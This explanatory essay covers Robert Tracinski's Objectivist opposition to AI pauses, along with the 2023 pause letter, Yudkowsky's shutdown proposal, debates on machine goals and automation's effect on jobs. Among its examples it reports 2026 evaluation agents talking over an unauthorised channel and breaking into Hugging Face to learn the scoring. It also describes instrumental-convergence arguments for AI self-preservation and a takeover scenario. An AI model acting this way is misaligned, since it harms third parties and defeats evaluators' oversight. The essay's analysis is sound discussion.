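# Robert Tracinski's opposition to AI pauses and precautionary AI regulation

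## Robert Tracinski and the 2023 calls to halt AI

Robert Tracinski is an American essayist who applies the philosophy of the novelist Ayn Rand to politics, culture and technology. He has written about automation since the early 2010s, and he believes that popular fear of intelligent machines comes from misunderstanding what they are. In the spring of 2023, that fear led a large group of technologists and researchers to ask the companies building the most capable AI systems to stop for six months.

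An AI pause is a halt, voluntary or imposed, to training AI systems above a stated level of capability. Developers train a model by adjusting it on large quantities of data, so a pause stops them from making stronger systems but leaves existing ones running. Precautionary regulation is a broader idea, covering any rules that restrict a technology until its makers show that it is safe, rather than after it has caused harm. The 2023 letter called for both. Tracinski's reasoning counts against both, although he set out much of it before the letter appeared.

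### Tracinski's work and philosophy

Tracinski studied philosophy at the University of Chicago and has worked as a writer, lecturer and commentator for more than 25 years, according to the Atlas Society's biographical page, *Robert Tracinski*. His main outlet is The Tracinski Letter, a newsletter on politics and culture written from "an individualist perspective" (Atlas Society, 2021). He also edits Symposium, a journal of political liberalism, and writes a column for Discourse, a magazine of the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University. He previously edited and published The Intellectual Activist, a review for followers of Rand.

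Technology has been a steady part of this work. In 2016 the podcast Becoming An Ayn Rand Hero introduced him as a commentator on futurism, among other subjects, and pointed listeners to his writing at RealClearFuture. He later started *The Free Market Futurist*, a newsletter about innovation. Its front page recommends Jason Crawford's The Roots of Progress and James Pethokoukis's Faster, Please!, two publications of the "progress movement", a loose network of writers who want faster technological and economic growth and think modern societies now undervalue it.

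He is also a senior fellow of the Atlas Society, which promotes Rand's philosophy, Objectivism. Objectivism holds that people survive by using reason and that government should do nothing beyond protecting individual rights. Tracinski has written a reader's guide to Rand's novel *Atlas Shrugged*, and in February 2023 he was about to teach a ten-part course on her thought called The Prophet of Causation. He has since expanded the course into a book, which he publishes chapter by chapter, according to Reletter's listing for *The Prophet of Causation*.

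The theme of the course explains much of his approach to AI. In an interview with the podcast The Secular Foxhole (2023), he started from Rand's essay "Causality Versus Duty". On this reading, a person chooses goals, above all living and prospering, and cause and effect determine what that person must do to reach them. Morality is therefore not a set of commandments from God or society. Tracinski derives rights in the same way. He thinks a right refers to the causal fact that people cannot grow food, build shelter or make anything else they need unless they are free to act. Many philosophers, he said, instead treat a right as something that society agrees to grant. Someone who holds Tracinski's view will want a strong reason before a government forbids an activity that has not yet hurt anyone.

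Tracinski bases his doubts about machine minds on a second idea from Rand, that thinking has a biological function because living things need to understand the world to stay alive. He acknowledges how far he has extended this idea, and told an audience in December 2021 that Rand never wrote much about computers because the subject was new late in her life. She did write about engines and motors, and called a machine a frozen form of human intelligence because someone had worked out how to do a task and fixed that knowledge in metal. Tracinski extends the metaphor, describing the promise of AI as human intelligence in liquid form, able to take the shape of whatever task its user sets.

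It isn't obvious that Tracinski should be called a libertarian. Rand favoured free markets and a minimal state, but she despised the libertarian movement, calling its members "hippies of the right", partly because it accepted anarchists. Many Objectivists still refuse the label. The Atlas Society is more tolerant of libertarians. Its founder, the philosopher David Kelley, broke with Rand's heirs around 1990 after they attacked him for speaking to a libertarian group. Kelley still rejects anarchism. During Tracinski's 2021 talk, Kelley compared people who want to abolish government to cranks who try to build a perpetual motion machine.

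Tracinski calls himself a "liberal", in the older sense of someone who wants to limit the state's power over the individual. *Robert Tracinski on Left and Right Illiberalism*, Juliette Sellgren's podcast interview with him, covers his view of liberalism and the threats to it from left and right. The word "libertarian" does not appear in the Atlas Society's biography, the short one at Quillette's *Robert Tracinski*, or the Bluesky profile where he lists his current posts. One of those posts is director of the Executive Watch, a project on abuses of presidential power for The UnPopulist, which is critical of authoritarian politics. "Objectivist" and "liberal" are therefore safer descriptions of him than "libertarian".

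### The open letter of March 2023

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* in March 2023. Its signatories wanted to slow the laboratories that train frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The frontier model that month was GPT-4, which OpenAI had released on 14 March. By 29 March the letter was international news, and more than 1,100 people had signed it, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak (Kahn, 2023, *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*, Fortune).

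The signatories' main request was that all AI laboratories immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause had to be public and verifiable, and it had to include every important developer. If the laboratories could not arrange this quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. They objected to a race towards ever larger models that not even their makers could understand or reliably control, but they did not ask for an end to AI research in general. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols, with outside auditors to check that developers followed them.

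Four questions carried the argument for the pause:

- Should people let machines flood their channels of information with propaganda and untruth?
- Should they automate away all jobs, including the fulfilling ones?
- Should they develop nonhuman minds that might one day outnumber, outsmart and replace them?
- Should they risk losing control of their civilisation?

The signatories held that unelected technology executives should not decide such matters. They then proposed a rule that would outlast any six-month halt, under which developers should build powerful AI systems only once there is good reason for confidence that the effects will be positive and the risks manageable. The larger a system's possible effects, the stronger that confidence would have to be. This rule is plainly precautionary because it puts the burden of proof on the developer. OpenAI had recently written that at some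 point it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and for the most advanced projects to limit the growth of the computing power they used. The signatories quoted this statement and replied, "That point is now."

For the longer term, they wanted new regulatory authorities dedicated to AI to oversee and track highly capable systems and large pools of computing power. They asked for watermarks to help people tell real material from synthetic, a system of auditing and certification, and legal liability for harm caused by AI. They also wanted public funding for technical safety research, and well-funded institutions to help societies, particularly democracies, cope with the economic and political disruption they expected.

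Certification can stop a developer before anything has gone wrong, whereas liability makes a developer pay for harm afterwards. A critic of precaution can therefore accept liability and reject certification without contradiction.

### Yudkowsky's demand for a shutdown

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, had warned about advanced AI for some twenty years. He respected those who signed the letter and thought a six-month pause was better than nothing, but he did not sign because he thought the letter understated the danger and asked for far too little. He gave his reasons in Time magazine on 29 March 2023, in the essay *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*.

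The letter had warned about systems that compete with humans. Yudkowsky was concerned with what happens once a system becomes smarter than humans, and he thought a laboratory might cross that line without noticing. He wrote that the most likely result of building such a system under anything like present conditions was that everyone on Earth would die. Human extinction is the extreme case of existential risk, which also includes a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

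Yudkowsky's argument requires only a machine that pursues some aim competently and gives human life no weight. Even without hating people, it could treat them as obstacles or as atoms to use for something else. To prevent this, developers would have to solve alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the aims its developers or users intend. Yudkowsky saw no workable plan for doing so. By his account, OpenAI's stated intention was to have a future AI do the alignment work, and he thought that this alone should alarm any sensible person.

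Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that a six-month pause was too short. More than sixty years had passed between the first proposals for artificial intelligence and the systems of 2023. He thought that making superhuman intelligence safe, in the minimal sense that it does not kill literally everyone, could take at least half that time, or thirty years or more.

Yudkowsky argued that time alone would not be enough either. Engineers usually learn to handle a new technology by building something, seeing it fail, and building a better one, but he denied that this would work for superhuman AI. If the first attempt goes wrong, he wrote, "you do not get to learn from your mistakes, because you are dead". Most of his policy follows from this claim. If it is true, it makes no sense to wait for evidence of harm before regulating, but if there will be second chances, correcting faults as they appear becomes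 a serious alternative.

He proposed a worldwide, indefinite ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. States would shut down the large clusters of specialised chips used to train AI models and track every such chip sold. They would also cap the computing power anyone may use to train a system, and lower the cap over the years as algorithms became more efficient. He might allow one exception, for systems trained only on problems in biology, but would drop it if it complicated matters.

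Finally, Yudkowsky argued that if a country outside the agreement built a banned computing cluster, the others should be willing to destroy the data centre by airstrike, and should fear a shooting war less than a breach of the ban. He added that nuclear powers should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange if that was necessary to prevent large training runs. Within days, a reporter raised the essay at a White House press briefing.

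Support for slowing down has since spread to the AI labs. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* that 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter in 2026 calling for the ability to pace AI development, and that both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it.

### What Tracinski has said about AI, and when

Most of Tracinski's datable statements on AI come from before the letter:

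- About 2011 to 2013, before the letter: an article titled "We Are All Obsolete Now", on the automation of office work. The date rests on his own recollection in 2021 that he had written it eight or ten years earlier.
- 7 December 2021, before the letter: a talk and discussion, The Atlas Society's *Are the Robots Going to Take Our Jobs?* (2021).
- 2022, before the letter: a panel on automation, robotics and AI with the philosopher Stephen Hicks, whose transcript appeared the following February as the Atlas Society's *GALA 2022 Objectivism & Technological Trends Panel* (2023).
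- By mid-February 2023, before the letter: the essay "Why Robots Won't Eat Us", in Discourse.
- 17 February 2023, before the letter: the Secular Foxhole interview, which its hosts released three days later as Schofield and Lindeskog (2023), *Robert Tracinski on Causation, Robots, and AI*.
- May 2025, after the letter: a repost on Bluesky, in someone else's words, condemning President Trump's dismissal of the head of the US Copyright Office and linking it to Musk's wish to train AI models on copyrighted works. The subject is executive power, not the pace of AI.
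- No calendar date: "The AI Doomsday Cult", a post that Reletter's *The Free Market Futurist* lists with a subtitle joking about James Cameron, the director of *The Terminator*. The title leaves little doubt about his attitude, but a title is not an argument.

In his 2021 talk, Tracinski defined artificial intelligence as anything that gets a machine to do what would otherwise require human intelligence. The term does not imply that the machine thinks. A pocket calculator qualifies, even though the only intelligence involved belongs to the person who designed its circuits.

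Tracinski rejected two attitudes toward AI. The dystopian one is that machines will learn to do everything and leave everyone without work, or will take over and kill people. He blamed this idea on Hollywood, which he said gave the public its only picture of AI. The utopian one, which he associated with the former presidential candidate Andrew Yang, is that governments can tax the owners of the robots and pay everyone else an income for staying at home. Tracinski expects augmentation, in which machines make workers more productive instead of replacing them.

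In the same talk, Tracinski argued that rich countries have grown complacent and spend their energy on culture wars and the size of the welfare state when human technology is still near its beginning. In his most direct remark about speed, he said he wanted "everybody racing as fast as possible" into a science fiction future. He named warp drive, if physics allows it, and computers that come ever closer to human intelligence or extend it as things worth attempting.

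At the time of the February 2023 interview, ChatGPT was less than three months old, and Tracinski had noticed that it invented facts and cited books that did not exist. He attributed such failures to poor programming, missing guardrails or users who were trying to break the system. He rejected the "overly apocalyptic view" that machines would rebel, arguing that they have no motives or power of choice. He also approved of how OpenAI had released the program, because he thought that letting the whole internet look for ways to make it fail would teach its makers far more about its weaknesses than their own tests had. He expected progress to follow. Six weeks later, Yudkowsky said that this method of learning from failures was unavailable for superhuman AI.

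Tracinski's remarks imply that he would oppose a pause. On his account, a machine cannot have a hostile will, so a halt to training would give up real gains to guard against something that cannot exist. It would also slow the race he wants people to run. He made the remarks before the letter was published, so they are not a reply to it, but they do address two of its subjects, jobs and nonhuman minds. They apply less to its question about propaganda, because people can flood the internet with falsehoods using a machine that has no will of its own.

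## Whether a machine could have motives of its own

Tracinski's confidence that machines will not turn on people rests on an argument about living things. He set it out in his December 2021 talk for the Atlas Society and returned to it, with better examples, in a February 2023 interview with The Secular Foxhole. Software transcribed both conversations and garbled some names, so the exact wording is unreliable, but the steps of the argument are clear.

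### The argument from life

Tracinski's definition of AI is broad enough to include a pocket calculator, so it leaves open whether any machine thinks. His argument about what thinking requires starts from Rand's idea that reason is a means of survival. People who failed to understand their surroundings once risked being eaten by a lion, he says, and today they risk putting their savings into a Ponzi scheme. He concludes that all reasoning is motivated, in the sense that people need to think to live.

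He believes need shapes the mind long before a person begins to reason. When his children were small, he read about how infants learn to see and was struck by the importance of movement. An infant learns about objects by seeing them from different positions, and it has to do the moving itself to see how its own actions change the view. It also has a stake in the result, because what it learns affects whether it is fed and warm.

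Tracinski names three things that people have and machines lack:

- Consciousness, by which he means direct contact with the world. A program that recognises birds learns from thousands of photographs that researchers have chosen and labelled. People go out and observe birds, whereas the program has only the data its makers feed it.
- Volition, the power of choice. Its use in thinking is that a person can notice that an idea has gone wrong and say no to it. Conspiracy theorists have given up this power, he says, and schizophrenia damages it.
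- Motivation. A computer has no needs, so it makes no difference to the computer whether it identifies the bird, or even whether anyone leaves it switched on.

Tracinski thought some of these gaps were deeper than others. In 2021 he allowed that engineers might one day give machines direct contact with the world, but he called volition a metaphysical mystery as well as a technical one. He said going to the Moon was easy compared with building a machine that could do everything a human can. For his main objection, he went beyond the common question of why a machine can't think and asked "why would it think".

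Tracinski applied this view to takeover fears most clearly at the 2022 Atlas Society panel with Stephen Hicks. An audience member asked what would stop a learning machine from learning to destroy. Hicks replied that superior intelligence is good or bad depending on its values, so developers have to build the right values into the machine. Tracinski partly disagreed. He again blamed Hollywood for the fear, citing the Terminator and HAL 9000, the murderous computer of *2001: A Space Odyssey*. He argued that because a robot has no needs and no will of its own, it will never be capable of conceptual thought as people are, and it will not compete with people or try to control them. He thought the people to fear were those who build and use the machines.

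Tracinski concludes from one premise that machines cannot think abstractly and that they have no motives. Either claim could be true without the other, so they need different evidence. A system might prove theorems without caring about anything, while another might pursue an aim with great persistence and never form an abstract idea, as many animals do.

### Abstract thought and the proofs of 2026

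Reason evolved to keep people alive, but it doesn't follow that only living things can reason. Birds evolved flight because it helped them survive, yet aeroplanes can fly with no need to survive. Tracinski's better argument is that motivation still plays a part in every act of thought. It leads people to connect some ideas and ignore others, and it makes them care whether they are right. He thought ChatGPT's invented references showed what happens without motivation. The chatbot's makers had designed it to give convincing answers rather than right ones, and once a bad prompt had sent it off course, it kept going like a rock rolling downhill.

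Other writers have reasoned similarly. Goldman (2023), in *Why AI Can't Think*, argued that a chatbot has no purpose for existing and so cannot tell what matters from what doesn't, an ability he considered essential to thought. David Kelley, in the discussion after Tracinski's 2021 talk, applied his perpetual-motion comparison to AI. He said that an engineer who reduces friction does useful work, but someone who expects a machine to equal and replace human intelligence is like a crank who wants to eliminate it.

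Mathematics is a good test of these claims because it is about as abstract as human thought gets. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recounts in the blog post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026). The problem, open since the late 1970s, concerns two quantities calculated from a square grid of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. For a grid with a and b in the top row and c and d below them, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For larger grids, both combine products that take one number from each row and each column. The determinant subtracts half of these products, while the permanent adds them all.

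The number of products grows extremely fast, passing two quintillion for a grid of 20 rows. The determinant has a shortcut that takes roughly n³ steps for a grid of n rows. Mathematicians had long suspected that the permanent has no comparable shortcut, and the new proofs show that no method using only additions and multiplications can compute it in a number of steps that stays below some fixed power of n. VP is the class of problems that have such a method, and VNP is a wider class that includes the permanent. Lance Fortnow, who works on the theory of computation, called the result "for now, the most important computational complexity result of the year" in his post *VP ≠ VNP* (November 2026).

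A computer cannot prove such a statement by trying cases, because the proof has to rule out infinitely many possible methods, including ones nobody has thought of. Reasoning about all of them at once is abstraction in the ordinary sense of the word. An AI model had also helped find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an old claim about when one set of polynomial formulas can undo another. The mathematician Terence Tao wrote in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026) that brute force was highly unlikely to have found it.

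In 2023 Tracinski presented his claim as a limit on performance, saying that human minds can "do things that machines are never going to be able to do". If abstract reasoning was one of those things, he was wrong about mathematics. He could reply that a proof is not a thought unless a conscious being understands it, and nothing in the mathematics refutes that. But if he meant only that machines have no experience as they work, his claim doesn't limit what they can achieve, so it shouldn't reassure someone who fears what they might achieve.

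The proofs also suggest that his account of error left out mechanical checking. He thought that a mind needs a stake in the truth to keep itself on track. Both proofs of VP ≠ VNP come with versions for Lean, a program that checks every step of a formal proof. Lean has no stake in anything, yet it rejects invalid steps more reliably than a person does. Mathematics is unusual in allowing such complete checking, so this doesn't show that machines can correct themselves equally well in politics or history. The proofs also don't test his point about direct contact with the world, since a mathematician needs to observe very little. People chose the problem, which fits his expectation that humans will decide what AI should work on.

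The psychologist Steven Pinker and Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, disagree about how far machine intelligence can go, among other things. Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate in September 2026. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) declined because, he said, such debates reward clever put-downs, and he offered written arguments instead. He objects to treating intelligence as a quantity that rises from animals through dull and clever humans to an all-knowing machine. In his view, any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment.

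In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) replied on 6 October that his case needs nothing so mysterious. GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the everyday sense, and later models will be more intelligent still. Early models could not work out that adding one trophy to two on a table makes three. By the time of his letter, an internal OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion. He adds that abilities tend to rise together, so the models best at translation are also best at writing sonnets and forecasting politics, often without special training in either. He grants that progress will level off eventually, but says nobody has given a good reason to expect it to do so just short of human ability. The proofs of November strengthen his side of this dispute. Pinker's point about experiment still matters in fields such as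 medicine, where a system can't settle a question by reasoning alone.

### Goals without needs

Pinker is a sceptic about AI doom, but he rejects the premise on which Tracinski's scepticism depends. In an older chapter on Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, Pinker wrote that information processing is sufficient to explain intelligence, and he credited Wiener with explaining purposes and goals in terms of feedback and control. The simplest example is a thermostat, which compares a room's temperature with a setting and switches the heating on or off to close the gap. It has no needs and presumably feels nothing, yet its behaviour is directed towards a result. When something disturbs a system with feedback, the system changes what it does until it reaches the same result, unlike a rock rolling downhill, which goes wherever the bumps send it.

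Training can produce much more elaborate versions of this. Developers give a model a task, score its attempts, and adjust it to make the kind of behaviour that scored well more likely. If planning ahead and working around obstacles raise the score, training strengthens those tendencies. The model doesn't need to be alive or conscious for this to happen. Because the score only approximates what the developers want, a model may learn to raise it by means they never intended, which is one form of the alignment problem.

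In *What Does AI Want?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry says he thinks the word "goal" misleads people. In his view, an evolved creature has a sense of self, a deep impulse to preserve itself, and drives that stay fixed across situations, whereas a digital system has no self, only narrow targets that depend on context. Boudry's version of the position is better than Tracinski's because Boudry accepts that machines pursue goals of a kind and denies only that those goals resemble an animal's. His version can also be tested, since researchers can observe whether a system's aims are narrow and tied to one context.

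Tracinski remarks that a computer doesn't care whether it is switched on. Another reply to this is that a system pursuing almost any goal has a reason to stay on, because it can't finish the job once somebody turns it off. It may have similar reasons to acquire resources or avoid human control. Writers on AI risk call this idea instrumental convergence, and they use it to predict self-preservation without assuming any instinct for it. Yudkowsky's essay relies on similar reasoning.

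Arepo (2026), a contributor to the forum LessWrong, argues in *Instrumental convergence is incoherent* that instrumental convergence has always been defined too vaguely to yield real predictions, and that on the best reading it describes the behaviour of AI systems poorly. Arepo, who disclaims expertise, compares it to other sweeping predictions made before there was any evidence, few of which came true. The objection has some force, because even if a perfect pursuer of goals would resist being switched off, we would still need to know how closely a trained model resembles one.

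Pinker's own argument against takeover is that intelligence and the desire for power are separate traits. ArtsJournal's *Afraid The Robots Will Take Over?* quotes him saying that people confuse the two because they happen to occur together in humans. He also finds the standard examples absurd. A machine that turned people into paperclips because its instructions mentioned only paperclips would be artificially stupid, he argues, and no technologically sophisticated society would build it and put it in charge. Tracinski can accept all of this, but Pinker reaches these conclusions without claiming that machines have no goals.

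The scenario Alexander helped write for the forecast *AI 2027* does not require the AI to desire power either. In one ending, as Pinker (2026) retells it in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, a superintelligent system behaves well until people believe they have solved alignment. It cures most diseases and ends poverty. Later it exterminates humanity because people have become an obstacle to its expansion. Alexander has estimated a one-in-five to one-in-three chance that AI will cause human extinction. Pinker thinks most such scenarios are preposterous, though he accepts that AI has real dangers.

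Hollis Robbins's *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (2026) is a satire in Rand's voice that judges the exchange between Alexander and Pinker. In Robbins's summary, Alexander holds that a machine can acquire goals its builders never intended, and that people will hand power over to it. Pinker replies that a machine that depends on human-made chips and electricity cannot easily do without humans. Robbins's Rand is willing to grant the unintended goals, but objects that a machine "wants nothing". Robbins invented the words, but Tracinski makes the same objection, and it doesn't answer Alexander. If a machine can act on goals its builders didn't intend, people have reason to worry whether or not it wants anything in the human sense.

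A person can accept that machines have motives and still reject Yudkowsky's conclusion. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) assumes that AI systems have motivations and that these may be alien. He argues that such a system can still be safe if it follows instructions in the situations that matter. On his approach, the practical task is to shape the system's motives and limit what it can do.

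### What OpenAI's agents did in July 2026

Some evidence about machine goals was not available to Tracinski in 2021 or 2023. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had communicated through an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be to learn how the evaluation's scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers.

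This is hard to reconcile with the picture of a rock rolling downhill, because the agents found ways around barriers and cooperated towards an end that OpenAI had not given them. But METR's account of their motive includes no malice or wish to rule anyone. Tracinski said in 2023 that AI programs go off the rails because of bad programming or missing guardrails, and he could say the same of this attack. Even if that explains it, Hugging Face still suffered the break-in.

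The finding does not establish what sort of motive this was. Investigators infer an agent's aims from what it writes and does, and the same record can fit different explanations. The agents may have had a lasting goal of scoring well, which they would carry into other work, or they may have learned a narrower habit in training of looking for the marking scheme whenever they appear to be in a test. The narrower explanation is close to what Boudry describes, and Arepo criticises the use of instrumental convergence to explain the attack. Neither explanation establishes whether the agents experienced anything. Researchers could learn more by giving similar agents tasks with no score to find, and observing whether they still go beyond their instructions and whether they try to avoid being shut down.

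## What automation does to work

A machine can put someone out of work whether or not it has motives. The open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* gives job losses as one reason for a pause. Tracinski counts automation among the main benefits of AI, so in his view a pause would delay better jobs rather than protect good ones. He developed this argument over roughly the decade before the letter came out.

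### The challenge to name a lost job

In a December 2021 talk for the Atlas Society, Tracinski answered the question of whether robots will take people's jobs with "kind of yes and no, but mostly, no". The "yes" applied to a good deal of office work. He said many jobs that require a college degree amount to complicated form-filling, which takes familiarity with the forms but little abstract thought. His example was LegalZoom, a website for simple legal tasks such as writing a will or incorporating a business. The customer answers a long questionnaire, and a preprogrammed decision tree selects the right forms. Tracinski doubted, however, that the number of lawyers was falling. He expected companies to automate much more work of this kind, and he welcomed this because it would free people for more productive work that requires thinking.

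Richard and Daniel Susskind draw a more radical lesson from LegalZoom and welcome the automation of legal work. *Automating the Professions*, in the Los Angeles Review of Books, criticises them for relying on the website's reputation for reliability and satisfied customers. The reviewer expects lawyers and software to work together, which is close to Tracinski's view.

Tracinski argues that when work is automated, people keep doing the jobs but use machines and produce far more. He had once challenged people, on Twitter as he recalled, to name one job that automation had eliminated since the industrial revolution began. Some replied with candlemakers, and he pointed out that Yankee Candle and similar companies still employ thousands of people. Somebody suggested sawyers, who used to cut logs into planks with large handsaws, but Tracinski had recently talked to a working sawyer who brings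 a small automated sawmill to a customer's property and turns felled trees into lumber. He conceded that typesetters no longer exist, but argued that web designers are their modern equivalent because they also put words into publishable form. When David Kelley brought up the horse and buggy, Tracinski said that many makers of car parts had started out supplying carriage makers.

Tracinski's claim is nearly right if taken literally. According to the blurb for Maxinomics' *Why AI Can't Take Your Job* (2026), a video on the history of automation, machines have fully eliminated only one of the job titles that the US Census has tracked over the past 60 years. But a title survives as long as anyone holds it, and Tracinski gave no figure for how many people made candles when households needed them for light. A typesetter who lost their job didn't necessarily have the skills to become a web designer,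 or enough working years left to learn them. His treatment of typesetters also makes the challenge almost impossible to meet, because nearly every vanished job served a purpose that someone else serves now.

An occupation can survive automation even when many of the people in it lose their work. In *Extinction-level capitalism*, Butterick gives the example of the tomato harvester, which he takes from the political theorist Langdon Winner. Researchers at the University of California, Davis developed the machine in the 1950s. It was so expensive that only growers with plenty of capital could buy one, and the others couldn't compete. The number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and some 32,000 jobs disappeared. People still grow tomatoes in California, so this example would not have met Tracinski's challenge.

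If a machine doubles what each worker in an industry produces, employment there holds steady only if customers buy twice as much. In a February 2023 interview about his Discourse essay "Why Robots Won't Eat Us", Tracinski told The Secular Foxhole that programmers using the AI tool Copilot could do twice as much work in the same time, although they still had to test the code. Whether that means more programmers or fewer depends on how much more software people buy once it is cheaper.

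Demand for computing has so far grown enough for employment to rise. Econlib's *AI Won't Kill Work, It Will Reinvent It* puts current US employment in computer occupations at about 4.8 million, after rapid growth since the late 1990s. Radiology is another case in Tracinski's favour. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, had predicted that AI would replace radiologists, but Bolt (2026) reports in *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong* that Hinton now admits he was wrong.

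Across the whole economy, new jobs have more than made up for lost ones. Bertolami (2026), in *What Happened To The So-Called AI Job Apocalypse?*, finds that US employment fell by 83% in word processing and 98.9% in video rental, but rose by 260% in warehousing. He counts nearly 20 million jobs lost in disrupted sectors over two decades, while total payrolls grew by 25.7 million, and concludes that 1.3 jobs appeared for each one destroyed. That ratio is too low because the payroll growth is already net of the losses. The rest of the economy must have added about 46 million jobs, or 2.3 for each one lost. These totals don't show whether the people who lost jobs got the new ones.

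### How automated output pays for human work

Tracinski also has a general economic reason to expect enough work, which he calls "Say's law of robots", after the French economist Jean-Baptiste Say. If an island has two people, one growing oranges and the other growing apples, the orange grower can get apples only by trading oranges, so his output is also his demand for the other person's goods. Tracinski infers that a society as a whole can never produce too much, because greater output gives people more to spend on one another's work.

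He combines this with Baumol's cost disease, the observation that pay rises even in jobs where productivity does not. A string quartet needs as many players and as much time to perform a piece as it did centuries ago. Yet musicians' pay has to rise as the rest of the economy grows richer, because employers have to compete with the other jobs musicians could take. Tracinski concludes that automation will enrich musicians, massage therapists and anyone else whose work customers still want a human to do, as well as the people who own or program the robots.

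The record of rich countries partly supports him. The economist David Autor (2024), in *Expertise, AI, and the Work of the Future*, observes that these countries have automated heavily while making labour more valuable. Workers there receive a larger share of economic activity than the world average of 54%, while in parts of Asia and North Africa the share is as low as 45%. Autor finds this remarkable and doesn't treat it as guaranteed. He notes that most people live on what they earn, so a society in which labour had lost its value would be very different.

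Tracinski's mechanism depends on employers competing for workers. The quartet's pay rises because its members could earn more elsewhere, and if machines did most of the jobs elsewhere, that pressure would weaken. Displaced workers might also crowd into music and massage, driving pay down. Suppose the orange grower on the island builds a robot that grows apples. Total output rises, as Say's law suggests, but the orange grower no longer needs to buy anything from the apple grower. Say's law explains why greater output can pay for more goods, but not who receives the income.

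### The objection to a basic income

If wages did fall sharply, governments would need another way to get income to people. In a working paper for the Brookings Institution, Anton Korinek (2022) proposes either spreading capital ownership widely or paying benefits. Tracinski has opposed a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone regardless of need, since well before the current AI boom.

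In 2013, Swiss campaigners gathered more than 100,000 signatures for a plan to pay every adult about $2,800 a month. An economist interviewed by Salon compared such an income to life in *Star Trek*, where a replicator makes a ham sandwich on request. Tracinski replied in *Star Trek vs. Atlas Shrugged Economics* (The Federalist, 2013) that this comparison treats the production of wealth as magic. He likened it to the thinking of the villains in Ayn Rand's *Atlas Shrugged*, who redistribute goods without understanding how anyone makes them. In 2021 he added that even a replicator would need an enormous supply of energy, which someone would have to work to produce.

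In his 2021 talk, Tracinski calls a basic income "democratized aristocracy", drawing on Alexis de Tocqueville's contrast between American and European attitudes to work. European aristocrats considered work ignoble and lived on the income from their estates. Tracinski says supporters of a basic income share this low opinion of work but want everyone to have the privilege of avoiding it. He thinks work can give a life meaning and value.

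Tracinski predicts that a basic income would divide society into two classes. An ambitious minority would run the automated systems and earn a great deal, while everyone else would live on the government's minimum and never develop the skills or habits of work. He compares the second group to residents of Cabrini-Green, a public housing project in Chicago, whom he thinks the welfare state lured into idleness. He also argues that if a country had introduced a basic income about 150 years ago and people had stopped working, it could at best have kept everyone at the living standard of 1880, without anything invented since. He doubts it could have done even that, because a complex economy takes skilled work to maintain.

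The comparison with welfare is weaker than it looks because people on means-tested programmes can lose their benefits when they take a job, whereas a universal payment continues alongside wages. A universal payment therefore removes one reason not to work, although a generous one could still lead some people to quit, and the taxes that fund it would reduce the reward for working. Tracinski's 1880 example also assumes that nearly everyone stops working.

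Korinek and Tracinski disagree mainly because they consider different circumstances. Tracinski's objection to paying people to stay out of work presupposes that employers still want them at a decent wage, while Korinek considers a future in which employers may not. Korinek notes that people could still work for structure, purpose and meaning, and that governments might have reason to encourage this, but he expects society would do better in the long run to find these benefits elsewhere. The labour economist Kathryn Anne Edwards takes a position between the two in Platformer's *An economist's case against the AI jobs-pocalypse*. She doesn't expect AI to create a permanently idle class, but she wants the government to repair the social safety net.

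### The employment figures of 2026

Tracinski's forecast can now be checked against several years of employment data. Rogers (2026) argues in *Here's why I'm still not panicking about AI, 88,000 layoffs later* that the 88,000 layoffs linked to AI by July 2026 don't amount to an apocalypse, and blames the slump in jobs on hype about AI rather than AI itself.

A count of layoffs linked to AI is a poor measure of AI's effect on employment. It can be too high because executives may prefer to credit AI for cuts caused by weak sales, or too low because it leaves out people companies decided not to hire. Researchers could estimate this effect better by comparing hiring at similar firms that did and did not adopt AI.

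Bertolami cites a Stanford review that found no large-scale job destruction from AI so far. He also cites an Economic Times report that AI skills are now part of nearly two-thirds of new hiring at global capability centres in India, the offices where multinational companies do work for their operations elsewhere. He treats this as job creation by AI, but AI didn't necessarily create the jobs that call for AI skills.

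Bertolami thinks the speed of job losses matters as well as their number. He measures speed by the "disruption half-life", the time an occupation takes to lose half its peak employment. If an occupation shrinks slowly, employers can let older workers retire without replacing them, but a fast decline pushes people out in mid-career. Tracinski's challenge doesn't account for speed, because a job title can survive whether most of its workers leave over fifty years or five.

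The Stanford finding fits Tracinski's expectation that people will keep finding work. He also predicted that the jobs would be better paid and more productive, which a count of jobs can't confirm. His examples also leave out people looking for a first job. His sawyer and his programmer already have work that a new tool can improve, but someone who can't get hired doesn't.

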